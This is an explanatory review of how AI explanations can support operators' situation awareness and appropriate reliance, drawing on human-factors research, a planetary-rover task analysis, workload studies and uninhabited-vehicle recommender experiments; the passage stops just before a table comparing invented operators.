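# Matching an AI system's explanations to the task of the person who must act on them

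## What an operator needs from an explanation

Many AI systems give a person something to act on, such as an alert, a score or a recommended plan. An explanation adds information about how the system reached that output, what it took into account, or where it is likely to go wrong. Developers use explanations to find faults in a model, and auditors use them to check it against rules. The operator, or end user, is the person who must decide or act on the output while the task is under way, such as a nurse, a ship's officer or a fraud analyst. An explanation is useful to the operator if it leads to a better action than the output alone would have.

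Suppose a monitoring system trained on past breakdowns raises an alert for a cooling pump during an operator's night shift at a chemical plant. A bar chart beside the alert shows how much each measurement contributed to the score: vibration 60 per cent, bearing temperature 30 per cent and motor current 10 per cent. The chart is correct and the operator understands it, but they still do not know whether to switch to the standby pump, run this one at a lower load until the maintenance crew arrives at seven, or leave it alone.

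An explanation helps only if the operator perceives it correctly, understands it in the context of the task, and can use it to choose an action. An operator who takes "60 per cent" for the probability of a breakdown has misread the chart. Another may read it correctly but not know that vibration with a hot bearing suggests wear, while vibration with low pressure at the inlet suggests vapour bubbles in the liquid. A third may know that the bearing is wearing out but be unable to choose an action without knowing how long it will last at this load and whether the standby pump is fit to run. A developer can easily leave those facts out because they are not about the model's reasoning.

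In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge cited a list of four kinds of advice that a computer can give an operator: underlying causes, their relative importance, the alternative actions available, and how to carry those actions out. The pump chart gives some information about the causes but none about the actions.

### Situation awareness

The night operator is missing what human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, calls situation awareness. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, adopts the engineer Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of the environment "within a volume of time and space", comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. At the pump, level 1 is seeing that vibration has risen, level 2 is understanding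 that the bearing is wearing out, and level 3 is expecting it to seize before seven.

An operator can have good situation awareness and still choose badly. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, endorses the concept but separates awareness from decision, choice and action, which is why this section treats support for action as a separate condition. Projection lets an operator foresee that a pump will fail tonight, but the operator needs further support to choose between switching to a standby pump and lowering the load.

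The levels also help locate what went wrong. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care*, an analysis of 200 reported incidents, lists Endsley's catalogue of errors. At level 1, the data may be missing, hard to detect, unobserved, misperceived or forgotten. At level 2, the person may have no adequate mental model (a lasting understanding of how a system works and when it fails), may apply the wrong one, or may rely too much on default values. At level 3, projection may fail because the person lacks an adequate mental model or assumes that a current trend will continue. An extra chart on the screen can supply missing data, but it does much less for an operator who misunderstands the pump, and may even give that operator more to misinterpret.

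### Why automation weakens it

The alert reaches someone who has probably not been thinking about the pump. Bainbridge described how this happens in process plants. People who run a plant by hand keep in mind mainly the results of their own predictions and decisions about the process, rather than raw readings, and this picture takes time to build. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who only supervises an automatic controller never builds this picture. When the controller fails, that person has to act quickly on minimal information, with skills that have faded from lack of use.

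Telling people to watch more closely does not solve this. Bainbridge noted from studies of vigilance that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken, and operators do not monitor equipment well once it has worked acceptably for a long time. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so that the trend becomes visible only when it is beyond control.

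Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, restates the general pattern as the "automation conundrum". The more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust it is, the less likely its human overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over manually. The claim is about how operators respond once something has gone wrong, so a more reliable system may well have fewer accidents overall even if its operators catch a smaller share of the remaining failures. Endsley attributes the loss to poor displays, lapses in vigilance, complacency, and reduced mental engagement with the task. She cites a count of 26 accidents among major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing. The count leaves out flights on which pilots misunderstood the automation but landed safely, and flights on which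 they understood it well, so it illustrates the problem but is a poor measure of how common it is.

According to Endsley, AI makes it harder for a person to build a mental model of a system and to keep that model accurate. A system that has learned from data has no visible rules to base a mental model on, and retraining may change the system's behaviour after the person has built one.

An operator may have spent the last five hours on something else and need to know the state of the pump before the reasons for the alert. A designer who knows the pump's state assumes that the person reading the bar chart knows it too. The operator may not realize that they lack this information. Endsley reports a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found very poor correlation between objective measures of people's situation awareness and their own ratings of it. An operator's statement that an explanation was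 clear is therefore weak evidence that it worked.

### Misuse, disuse and appropriate reliance

An operator can accept a recommendation that is wrong or reject one that is right. These errors are examples of what Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called misuse, which is over-reliance on automation, and disuse, which is neglecting or underusing it. John Lee and Katrina See give real cases of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

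Disuse often has a sensible cause. Parasuraman and Riley trace much of it to false alarms, which become common when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the fault is. Suppose a pump develops a fault in one hour in a thousand, and the alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1 per cent of the healthy hours. In a thousand hours it sounds about eleven times, and about ten of those are false. An operator may reasonably learn to ignore the alarm, but will then miss the real fault.

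An explanation should help the operator rely on the system appropriately, which means following it when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats reliance as a behaviour and trust as an attitude that guides it without fully determining it. For example, an operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. The paper also describes the resolution of trust, which is how precisely it distinguishes levels of capability, and its specificity, which is how far it attaches to a particular function or component. An operator whose trust is highly specific might trust the pump monitor on bearing wear and doubt it on vapour bubbles. A single overall accuracy figure cannot produce that kind of trust, but an account of which faults the system recognises well might.

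More scepticism does not always improve an operator's decisions. If the monitor gives the right advice in 90 cases out of 100, an operator who always follows it takes 90 right actions. Suppose that, with an added explanation, the operator catches five of the ten errors but also rejects nine of the 90 correct recommendations. The total falls to 86, even if every override of bad advice leads to the right action. This explanation would still look successful in an experiment that measured only how many errors people caught.

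The opposite danger is that an explanation simply makes people more compliant. The National Academies committee reviewed research in which explanations increased trust at the risk of over-reliance, including studies where the explanation gave people no meaningful new information. So a rise in trust counts in an explanation's favour only if the system deserved more trust in those cases.

### Transparency now, explanation afterwards

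The National Academies committee distinguishes display transparency from explainability by when the operator gets the information. Display transparency gives the operator a real-time understanding, as part of situation awareness, of what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Explainability covers the logic, factors or reasoning behind an action or recommendation that the system has already produced.

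According to Endsley (2019), in *Explainable and Transparent AI*, a transparent display has to tell the operator what information the system has and lacks about the situation, what it is doing and why, and what it will or can do in the near future. It also has to show the limits of the system's performance and whether the system can handle the coming conditions or the operator needs to intervene. Her example was the Boeing 737 MAX 8, with indications for MCAS, the automatic function that could push the aircraft's nose down, and for disagreement between the sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air. A pilot can use both indications immediately without an explanation of the software's logic.

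The committee states as its opinion that people in time-pressed work will rely mainly on display transparency to make decisions. It expects explanations mostly to improve the person's mental model, which helps with later decisions. It reasons that people under high workload cannot absorb an extensive explanation, so it has to wait for a quieter period or a review after the event.

An explanation can still affect the present decision if the operator has yet to act and has time to take it in. The night operator, with perhaps half an hour to choose a pump, has that time, but a driver with two seconds to take the wheel does not. Calling such an explanation "backward" can mislead, because the operator may not decide whether to accept a recommendation until minutes or hours after the system computes it. The committee describes an explanation that accompanies a recommended course of action before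 the person decides. It also allows that a system may offer reasons unprompted, with the recommendation or even before it.

The committee also reports an argument against relying on real-time displays when operators must act quickly. The argument, which it credits to Miller (2021), is that people in demanding military settings are too overloaded to evaluate an AI system as it runs, so transparency has to come beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in debriefings. The committee leaves the matter to further research. Whether operators can use a real-time display depends on how much attention their task leaves free, which designers can measure for a particular job. There is little reason to expect the same answer for a bridge watch and a hospital ward.

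Either kind of display should include the system's confidence, but a single percentage does not show the source of the uncertainty. The committee draws on a model by Endsley and Jones that separates uncertainty in the data, in the system's interpretation of the data, in its projection of what will happen, and in whether a chosen action will have the desired result. If the monitor shows "70 per cent confident", the operator cannot tell whether a sensor is noisy, which would be a reason to check it, or whether the diagnosis is doubtful or the time to failure is hard to predict, which would not.

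### Forms of explanation

Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to an output, as in the pump's bar chart. For images, it often produces a heat map that colours the regions that contributed most.

A contrastive explanation gives the reason the system chose one option over a particular alternative, which researchers call the foil. For the pump, the explanation might be that the system recommended the standby pump over a lower load because a lower load would leave the reactor too hot.

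A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for the output to be different. For example, the monitor might show that the alert would clear if vibration fell from 7 to 4 millimetres per second while every other reading stayed the same.

That last statement is true of the model but could mislead the operator about the pump. Moving the sensor to a quieter spot would also bring the reading down to 4 and clear the alert, but the bearing would keep wearing out. Feature attribution can mislead in a similar way, since an input can score high because it tends to accompany faults rather than cause them. A contrastive explanation fits the operator's decision best, if its foil is an option the operator is considering.

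In Endsley's view, techniques such as heat maps have often served developers better than end users. A heat map shows which features the system matched in one case, but the user must still work out, over many cases, how the system will behave in others. She cites Druce and colleagues (2021), who found that people readily adopt highly inaccurate models of how an AI system works and that these models are hard to correct.

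Earlier systems seemed to have an advantage because they reasoned with rules that a person could read. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on bacterial infections, used rules of the form "if these findings hold, then there is evidence for this organism". To explain a conclusion, it listed in order the rules that had led there. This meets a requirement that Bainbridge set for any computer whose decisions a person must monitor in detail. The computer should decide by methods, and at a rate, that the person can follow, even if another method would be technically more efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace back through it to find where the disagreement begins.

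According to the National Academies committee, such traces improved trust and insight but were still unsatisfactory, because they rested on a narrow idea of what people want from an explanation. A trace sets out the full path to a conclusion, whatever the reader already knows or wants to find out. The committee borrows the word "soliloquies" for the extreme form, in which a system sets out all of its reasoning. At best, readers get more than they asked for, and at worst, they get a kind of reasoning they do not understand. A doctor who wanted to know why MYCIN chose one drug over another had to search for the answer in a record of everything the program had done. This matters for newer methods because MYCIN's explanations were unsatisfactory even though they were faithful to its reasoning, which explanations of a neural network seldom can be.

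### Is situation awareness more than a label?

Some researchers reject situation awareness, the concept on which much of this relies. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argue that their field is prone to folk models, everyday notions that pass for scientific ones. Folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large construct into measurable parts. No observation can falsify them, and people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. The paper's worked example is complacency, but the criticism also applies to situation awareness. Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015), in *Situation awareness*, the introduction to a journal debate on the subject, describe the reasoning as circular, because the operator's error is explained by a lack of awareness and the evidence for the lack of awareness is the error. Dekker and Hollnagel would have researchers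 pay less attention to inferred states of mind and more to characteristics of performance. On this view, "the operator lost awareness of the pump" explains nothing, but an investigator can check the statement "the operator did not open the pump's trend page in the forty minutes before it failed".

In the 2015 debate, Dekker added that people who talk about lost awareness also tend to blame individuals and ignore defects in the system around them.

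In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, Endsley (2015) reviews the criticisms of her model and argues that they are based on misreadings of it. According to Carsten and Vanderhaegen's summary, her contribution to the journal debate defends situation awareness as a valid and distinct construct, backed by theory, that helps to diagnose how to improve a design. She denies that using the construct implies blaming the operator.

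The charge of circularity is strong against accident reports that infer a loss of awareness from the crash. It is much weaker when researchers question people about the situation during a task and compare their answers with the facts, because they measure awareness before the outcome occurs. The National Academies committee cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance, which it could not do if it were only a synonym for failure. But that count doesn't show how many studies looked for a link and found none. Prediction also doesn't establish a mechanism, since a low score shows that the operator did not know the bearing was failing but not why. The concept is better supported as a way to list and test what an operator needs to know than as the cause of an accident.

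Even that list is open to challenge. Sarter and Woods, whom Carsten and Vanderhaegen quote, wrote in 1995 that it seemed "futile" to look for the most important contents of situation awareness, because the significance of any piece of data depends on its context. This rules out a universal template for explanations, but human-factors researchers have methods for working out the contents one role at a time, based on the goals and decisions of each job.

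## Two users of one planetary rover

A designer can work out what an explanation should contain by listing the decisions a person has to make and what each one requires. Sanneman and Shah (2022) apply this approach to an imaginary rover on another planet in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*. The rover is looking for water, which is more likely near certain types of rock, and it identifies rocks with a camera and an image classifier. A learned policy chooses its next action. Driving and scientific tasks take time, some rocks are worth more than others, and the rover has to stay within its power supply and avoid ground it cannot cross.

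An engineer and a scientist supervise the rover. The engineer monitors its health, the scientist monitors its scientific work, and either can request a new action during the mission. They work with the same machine and software, but an explanation that helps one may be useless to the other.

### What, why and what next

SAFE-AI, which Sanneman and Shah first published in a preliminary form in 2020, sorts explanations by the three levels of situation awareness:

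- Level 1 is what the system did or is doing, including its inputs and outputs.
- Level 2 is why it did so, and what this means for the system's goals.
- Level 3 is what it will do next, what it would do in other circumstances, or what would have to change for the outcome to be different.

A contrastive explanation belongs at level 2 and a counterfactual one at level 3. Level 3 supports two kinds of prediction. A person can start with a change, such as a longer drive, and work out the result (forward simulation), or start with the result they want and work out what would have to change to get it (backward reasoning).

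The boundaries between the levels are loose. A finished plan counts as level 1 when it is the output of a planning program, but as level 3 once the rover is carrying it out, because the engineer can then use it to foresee the next move. The levels work better as a checklist than as a theory. According to Sanneman and Shah, much of the research on explaining AI falls at level 2, so a designer who adopts a popular technique may well provide no information at the other two levels.

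The framework covers only the part of situation awareness that concerns the AI system. An engineer also has to know about a dust storm or a worn wheel, which an explanation of the rover's policy might not include. The framework starts from what a person needs, unlike the earlier SAT transparency model, which starts from what an agent can disclose about itself.

### From goal to decision to information

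Sanneman and Shah recommend finding out what each person needs through goal-directed task analysis, a method that Endsley describes. The analyst lists a person's major goals and subgoals, then the decisions that each subgoal requires, and finally the information needed for each decision at the three levels. An item goes on the display only if a decision depends on it.

The table applies the method to the rover. The last three rows come from Sanneman and Shah, and the goals and decisions above them are one plausible way to complete the analysis.

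| | Engineer | Scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Keep the rover working | Find signs of water |
| Subgoal | Keep the battery above its reserve | Spend time on the most promising rocks |
| Decision | Allow, drop or move the next science task | Analyse this rock, photograph it again or choose another |
| Level 1: what | Battery charge, terrain, planned path, next stop, next science task | Image of the rock, its classification, next science task |
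| Level 2: why | Energy used by the path and by each possible task, cost of crossing each area | Features behind the classification, such as colour, and its sensitivity to light |
| Level 3: what next | Charge left after each possible task, farthest distance the rover can drive | Classification the rover would give in different light |

Suppose the rover photographs a rock in low sun and labels it as clay, which would make it a good place to look for traces of water. The display shows the scientist that colour contributed most to the label, and that the classifier would probably call the same rock basalt in midday light. The scientist can ask for another photograph at noon before committing the rover to a long analysis. Feature attribution is useful to the scientist because it points to colour, which the scientist knows depends on the light. It doesn't help the engineer, because the analysis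 uses the same energy whether the rock is clay or basalt.

The two jobs also depend on each other. If the engineer drops the science task to save power, the scientist has to hear about it early enough to choose a shorter task. For such cases, Sanneman and Shah recommend a variant of interdependence analysis, a procedure by Johnson and colleagues for working out what each member of a team must be able to observe and predict about the others. The variant would also cover what each member must be able to comprehend.

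Sarter and Woods objected that the importance of any piece of data depends on its context. Goal-directed task analysis partly answers this objection by tying each piece of data to a decision, which supplies the context. But it can do this only for decisions the analyst foresaw, and the users of a rover on unexplored ground will probably face some that nobody foresaw.

### The engineer's battery decision

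The numbers in this example are invented. The battery is at 60 per cent. The drive to the next site will use 25 percentage points and the science task there another 20, and mission rules require the rover to keep at least 20 per cent in reserve.

60 − 25 − 20 = 15

The rover would finish at 15 per cent, below the reserve, so the engineer has to drop the task or move it to another time or place. The drive alone would leave 35 per cent, which is acceptable.

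Backward reasoning helps the engineer choose between dropping the task and moving it. The plan would meet the reserve if the rover started with 65 per cent charge, if the drive used no more than 20 points, or if the task used no more than 15. An engineer who knows these thresholds can ask whether the rover could gain five points of charge by waiting, whether a similar rock is closer, or whether the scientist would accept a shorter analysis. If none of these is possible, the engineer has to drop the task.

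The quality of the estimates also matters. If the drive might use 20 to 30 points, the rover would finish with 10 to 20 per cent. Even the best case would only just meet the reserve, so the engineer can decide without a better estimate.

The engineer could do this subtraction from the level 2 figures. Sanneman and Shah accept that a very skilled user can sometimes get from level 2 to level 3 this way, but point out that the step often requires calculations that people cannot do by hand or in the time they have. In those cases the display should show the projected charge.

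The display could instead offer a feature attribution, with the battery contributing 0.45 to the policy's choice of site, rock type 0.35 and distance 0.20. The battery score measures how strongly the charge reading influenced the choice. The same 0.45 could accompany a plan that leaves the battery at 15 per cent or one that leaves it at 35. The score also does not show the direction of the influence, because a healthy charge may have favoured a long drive or a low charge may have ruled out an even longer one. A plus or minus sign would show the direction, but the engineer still could not tell whether the rover would finish above its reserve. If the reserve is a mission rule that the policy never learned, even a perfectly faithful account of the policy's reasoning will leave it out.

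A battery score close to zero would suggest that the policy ignores the battery, which would be worth reporting to the developers. The engineer would still have to do the subtraction.

### Testing awareness by freezing the task

An engineer who has seen the right figures may not have understood them. To check this, Sanneman and Shah propose a version of SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which Endsley introduced in 1988. The experimenter runs a simulation of the job, freezes it at random moments, blanks the displays and asks questions about the current situation. The experimenter draws the questions from the task analysis and scores the answers against the true state of the simulation.

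If the experimenter froze the mission just before the drive, the questions to the engineer might be:

- Level 1: What is the battery charge now? (60 per cent.)
- Level 2: How much charge will the drive and the science task use together, and how does that compare with what is available above the reserve? (45 points, against 40 available.)
- Level 3: If the rover carries out the whole plan, what charge will it have left, and will that meet the reserve? (15 per cent, and no.)

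The pattern of answers shows where the display fails. An engineer who gets the charge and the energy costs right but wrongly expects the rover to finish safely needs a projection, not a clearer battery gauge. But an engineer can answer all three questions correctly and still not know whether to drop the task or move it. A test of the explanation should also record what the engineer decides and how well it turns out.

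The technique has a practical limit, because nobody can freeze a real mission. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) argues that robots working with people outside the laboratory would need to assess those people's awareness passively, with minimal intervention, and preferably by watching them rather than having them wear gaze-tracking glasses or brain-wave headsets. Passive measures involve more guesswork. A camera may show that the engineer looked at the battery gauge, but not that they understood what 60 per cent meant for the drive.

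### How much a person can take in

The task analysis lists useful information, but the engineer may not have time to absorb all of it. Mental workload is the relation between the mental resources a task demands and those the person has available. If an explanation arrives when other work is using most of the engineer's attention, they may miss some or all of it.

Sanneman and Shah distinguish local workload, which depends on how much one message contains, from global workload, which depends on how many messages a person must handle over a period. For local workload they cite George Miller's 1956 rule that people can hold about seven "chunks" of information in short-term memory, give or take two. The battery message has five chunks: the charge, the drive, the task, the reserve and the result. A full map of terrain costs with a list of every possible science task would have far more. The rule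 is only a rough guide, since an experienced engineer may treat the whole power budget as one chunk.

Global workload can be a problem even when every message is short. If the rover made 40 stops a day and the engineer spent 90 seconds on the explanation for each, reading would take an hour. The designer could save most of that hour by sending a message only when the projected charge falls below the reserve, but then someone would have to notice when the warning system had stopped working, which is the difficulty Bainbridge described with alarms.

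The form of a message matters too. In Wickens's multiple resource model, people have partly separate capacities for processing different kinds of information, such as what they see and what they hear. An engineer studying a map may therefore take in a spoken battery warning more easily than a written one.

Extra information does not always add to workload. A projected charge of 15 per cent gives the engineer one more number to read but saves a calculation. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports a study of 213 people who worked on tasks involving Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which experiment to try next. They rated their workload on the NASA TLX, a standard questionnaire with six scales. Adding explanations reduced their ratings of mental demand and effort, and the three formats did not differ significantly in overall workload. Among people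 who received explanations as rules, average mental demand fell from 64.1 to 59.4 and effort from 60.8 to 54.5. The explanations came after a baseline phase, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

Researchers also disagree about how far to shorten an explanation. Sanneman and Shah cite work suggesting that people find minimal explanations easier to interpret, but also a 2013 study by Kulesza and colleagues in which completeness improved users' accuracy and trust more than conciseness did. If a designer shortens the battery message by leaving out the reserve, the message no longer gives the reason for the decision.

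### A formula for the trade-off

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, try to make the balance between understanding and workload precise. They study explanations of a reward function, which assigns a value to each situation and so determines what an AI system will try to achieve. Their explanations are abstractions, which simplify the function by grouping similar cases together. The information bottleneck, a method from information theory, chooses the groups so as to

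maximise I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

X is the full set of features describing a case, such as the location of a square on a map. Y is the quantity the person needs to predict, here the reward for that square. Z is the simplified description, such as the coloured zone that contains the square. I(Y; Z) is the description's informativeness, or the number of bits it retains about the reward. I(X; Z) is its complexity, or the number of bits it retains about the original features. β sets how heavily complexity is penalized, so a higher β produces fewer, broader zones.

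In an invented example of the formula, a map has eight equally likely squares. Four take 2 units of energy to cross and four take 8. Y is the energy needed to cross a square.

| Zones on the map | Complexity, in bits | Informativeness, in bits | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| One zone for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two zones, cheap and costly | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |
| Eight zones, one per square | 3 | 1 | 1 − 3β |
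| Two zones by position, each half cheap and half costly | 1 | 0 | −β |

For any β between 0 and 1, the map that divides the squares into easy and hard to cross scores highest. A map with eight zones gives no more information about how hard the squares are to cross, and it takes more effort to read. The map with two zones based on position is as simple as the best map but useless for planning a drive.

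Sanneman and colleagues tested whether the two mathematical quantities correspond to human understanding and workload. They replaced informativeness with distortion, the mean squared error in predicting the reward from the simplified description, to account for the size of errors. In the example, dividing the squares into cheap and costly zones gives a distortion of 0. If the zones are divided by position instead, the best guess for every square is 5, which is always wrong by 3, so the distortion is 9.

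In one experiment, 51 people saw heat maps that simplified the rewards in a five-by-five grid. The experimenters excluded six of them from the analysis for failed attention checks or incomplete answers. Each person worked with a "Manhattan" grid, where the reward fell steadily with distance from the best square, and a grid with random rewards. The maps had between one and eight zones. To vary distortion separately from complexity, the experimenters drew some maps to fit the reward and others to fit only the horizontal or vertical position. Participants then ranked features of the reward by importance, drew the path they thought would collect the most reward, and filled in the NASA TLX. A second experiment, with 47 people, used rewards that depended on the amount of blue in a colour.

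The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

| Reward function | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and quality of path | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Manhattan grid | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Continuous colour | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Discontinuous colour | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

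When the researchers pooled the data within each experiment and accounted for individual differences, complexity did predict workload in both experiments. Distortion predicted feature ranking in both, but it predicted path quality only in the grid experiment.

The very strong correlations for feature ranking are less impressive than they look, because someone who receives a map with the wrong rewards can hardly rank them correctly. A designer can learn more from the colour experiment, where people's paths did not improve. In the grid task, the heat map covered the squares through which people planned their path, but in the colour task they had to read each colour's value from a separate chart and apply it to the grid. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that this extra step was one cause, and that another was that some people found the best path by guessing. If they are right about the extra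 step, the engineer should see the projected charge on the route itself, not in a separate window.

Participants had no time limit and no other tasks, so the experiments address the mental load of a single explanation on its own, not during a busy shift. The method also assumed access to the true reward function, and the exact calculation may be too slow for larger problems.

Sanneman and colleagues propose that a designer set the highest acceptable workload, find the complexity it allows, and then minimise distortion at that complexity. The designer still has to use the task analysis to choose Y. A map that best preserves the scientific value of each site may blur the differences in energy use that the engineer needs to see. Mean squared error also gives equal weight to equal errors, although a mistake of five points matters much more to the engineer when the rover is close to its reserve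 than when the battery is nearly full.

### An AI teammate in a building game

Sanneman and Shah's rover is a thought experiment. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) tested explanations at the same three levels on people working with an AI teammate in Minecraft. Each pair had to build a four-level house from 89 parts. The AI could gather materials and craft some items but could not build, so the person did the building and could also gather. The two shared materials through a chest and could not chat, but the person could always see the AI's view of the game.

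The AI used one small decision tree to infer what the person was doing and another to choose its own action. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. The researchers designed both trees by hand and adjusted them after a pilot with 30 people to make the AI highly cooperative. They compared a display with no explanation, one with a status phrase such as "Chop Birch Wood", and one with the full decision tree and its active branch highlighted.

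In the first study, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. The game stopped every two minutes for SAGAT questions, three for each level of awareness.

| Display | Level 1: perception | Level 2: comprehension | Level 3: projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status phrase | No significant change | Better than no explanation | No significant improvement reported |
| Decision tree | No significant change | Better than no explanation and better than the status phrase | Better than no explanation |

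People could already see both players' views, which is probably why their perception did not improve. The decision tree did best at the higher levels, as SAFE-AI would predict. But some of the questions were about which features the AI considered in its decisions, and the tree had just displayed those features. The result therefore shows that people can absorb and remember a small tree, but not that they can use one.

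The second study tested that with 30 people who had each played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. Each participant built the house alone, then built it with the AI under each of the three displays. They believed the three displays belonged to three different AI teammates. Half the participants saw explanations only of how the AI chose its own actions, and the other half also saw how it inferred their actions. The researchers measured how long each team took to finish.

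Solo build times fell into two clusters, and Paleja and colleagues called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices. Novices finished sooner with the status phrase than with the decision tree or no explanation, and the tree gave them no benefit. Experts took longer with explanations than without them. They were also slower when the display showed both of the AI's trees than when it showed only the one for its own actions.

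Paleja and colleagues suggest that the tree overloaded the novices. They suggest that the experts could already anticipate such a cooperative teammate, so the explanations took up their attention with little benefit. This is plausible, but the evidence for overload is indirect. Participants rated their workload on the NASA TLX after each build, but the main paper does not report a significant difference in those ratings. The researchers also divided the participants into experts and novices after collecting the data, so the groups are small and the result needs to be replicated.

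Another possible reason for the novices' result is that the status phrase suited their decision better. A builder who is short of birch wood must decide whether to fetch some or keep building. The builder can decide at a glance from "Chop Birch Wood", whereas the tree also covers what the AI would do in situations that have not come up.

Participants overall rated the AI with the decision tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the AI with no explanation, although the tree did not make novices faster and explanations slowed experts down. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) similarly reports that sharing beliefs about teammates' goals improved people's perception of the collaboration but not their performance. A designer who chose between displays by asking users which they preferred could easily pick one that does not help them perform better.

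Paleja and colleagues measured awareness in people who watched the game and performance in people who played it, partly because SAGAT interrupts the task. Their studies therefore cannot show whether the people who understood the AI best also built fastest. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task*, Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026) studied performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference together in one simulator.

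An explanation may also be more useful if it shows people something they can change. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) describes a cooking game in which people can inspect and edit their AI teammate's decision tree between rounds. They have time to study the tree because they aren't cooking while they read it.

Detailed explanations may be worth the effort when a case is hard to judge. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, a 2025 study, people diagnosed spacecraft faults with AI advice, in equal numbers of scenarios with high and low uncertainty about the diagnosis. Participants did significantly worse when uncertainty was high, and the most advanced explanations helped most in those scenarios. Paleja's experts, by contrast, had a simple teammate whose behaviour they could probably guess. On a routine drive,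 the rover's engineer may need only the projected charge, but if the estimate for the drive is doubtful and the projected charge is close to the reserve, the engineer also needs to see why the estimate is doubtful.

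## Choosing among plans for uninhabited vehicles

An uninhabited vehicle is an aircraft, boat or ground vehicle with no crew on board. Armed forces use software to help operators decide which vehicle to send on a mission or which plan to follow. The software recommends an option, and the operator accepts or rejects it. In an experiment, researchers know which option is best, so they can count how often people accept good advice and reject bad advice.

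A group of psychologists at the University of Western Australia ran many of these experiments, using a task they designed in consultation with Australia's defence scientists. On each mission, a map shows a search area and two vehicles. Each vehicle has three scores: the time it needs to reach the area, how easily others could discover it, and the fuel it would use. Lower scores are better. A table gives the importance of each score for that mission, such as 80, 10 and 10 per cent. Symbols on the map mark conditions such as rain or traffic, but only a symbol on a vehicle's path matters, changing one of that vehicle's scores by a stated amount. An aid called the Recommender offers the vehicle it rates higher as Plan A and the other as Plan B.

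In an example mission with invented numbers, arrival time counts for 80 per cent and the vehicles are about equal on the other two scores. The map lists 20 minutes for an aircraft and 24 for a boat. A storm on the aircraft's path adds 8 minutes, for a total of 28, so the boat is the better choice. The Recommender does not account for the storm and recommends the aircraft. In one version of the task, the operator has 25 seconds to notice the error.

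### The SAT model

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed the SAT model of what such a system should disclose. Its three levels correspond to Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection. The right-hand column shows roughly how the Australian group applied them.

| Level | What the system discloses | In the vehicle task |
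|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals, intentions and proposed action | The recommended plan, and the importance the Recommender gives each score |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account | Which vehicle it rates better on each score, and which conditions it included |
| 3 | Its projections, the likelihood of success and any uncertainty | How much each condition changes a score, and the final score that results |

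In Endsley's model, each level of awareness builds on the one below, but Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate kinds of information, so a display can leave one out. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected result. Chen and colleagues aim for calibrated trust, so "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency".

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reports an experiment that compared the levels directly, using a simulated robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. The first of four displays showed the robot's location, resources and current goal. The second added the main reason for its current action, such as saving time. The third added projections of its resource use and arrival time, and the fourth also marked uncertain information. Participants understood the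 robot's reasoning and predicted its future state better with the projections than with the reasons alone. Marking the uncertainty brought no further benefit. The participants were watching for threats and had no decision to make about the robot, so the experiment tested whether they understood it but not whether they could act on that understanding.

### Measuring good and bad acceptance

Chen and colleagues suggest scoring an operator's decisions with signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well people distinguish a signal from noise. Disuse lowers the hit rate, which is the share of right recommendations that the operator accepts. Misuse lowers the correct-rejection rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects.

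Two further measures combine these rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate. F is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator accepts, or 1 minus the correct-rejection rate. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the operator tells right advice from wrong. Bias, c, is negative if the operator leans towards agreeing and positive if they lean towards rejecting.

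Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations and 75 are right. The table compares four invented operators.

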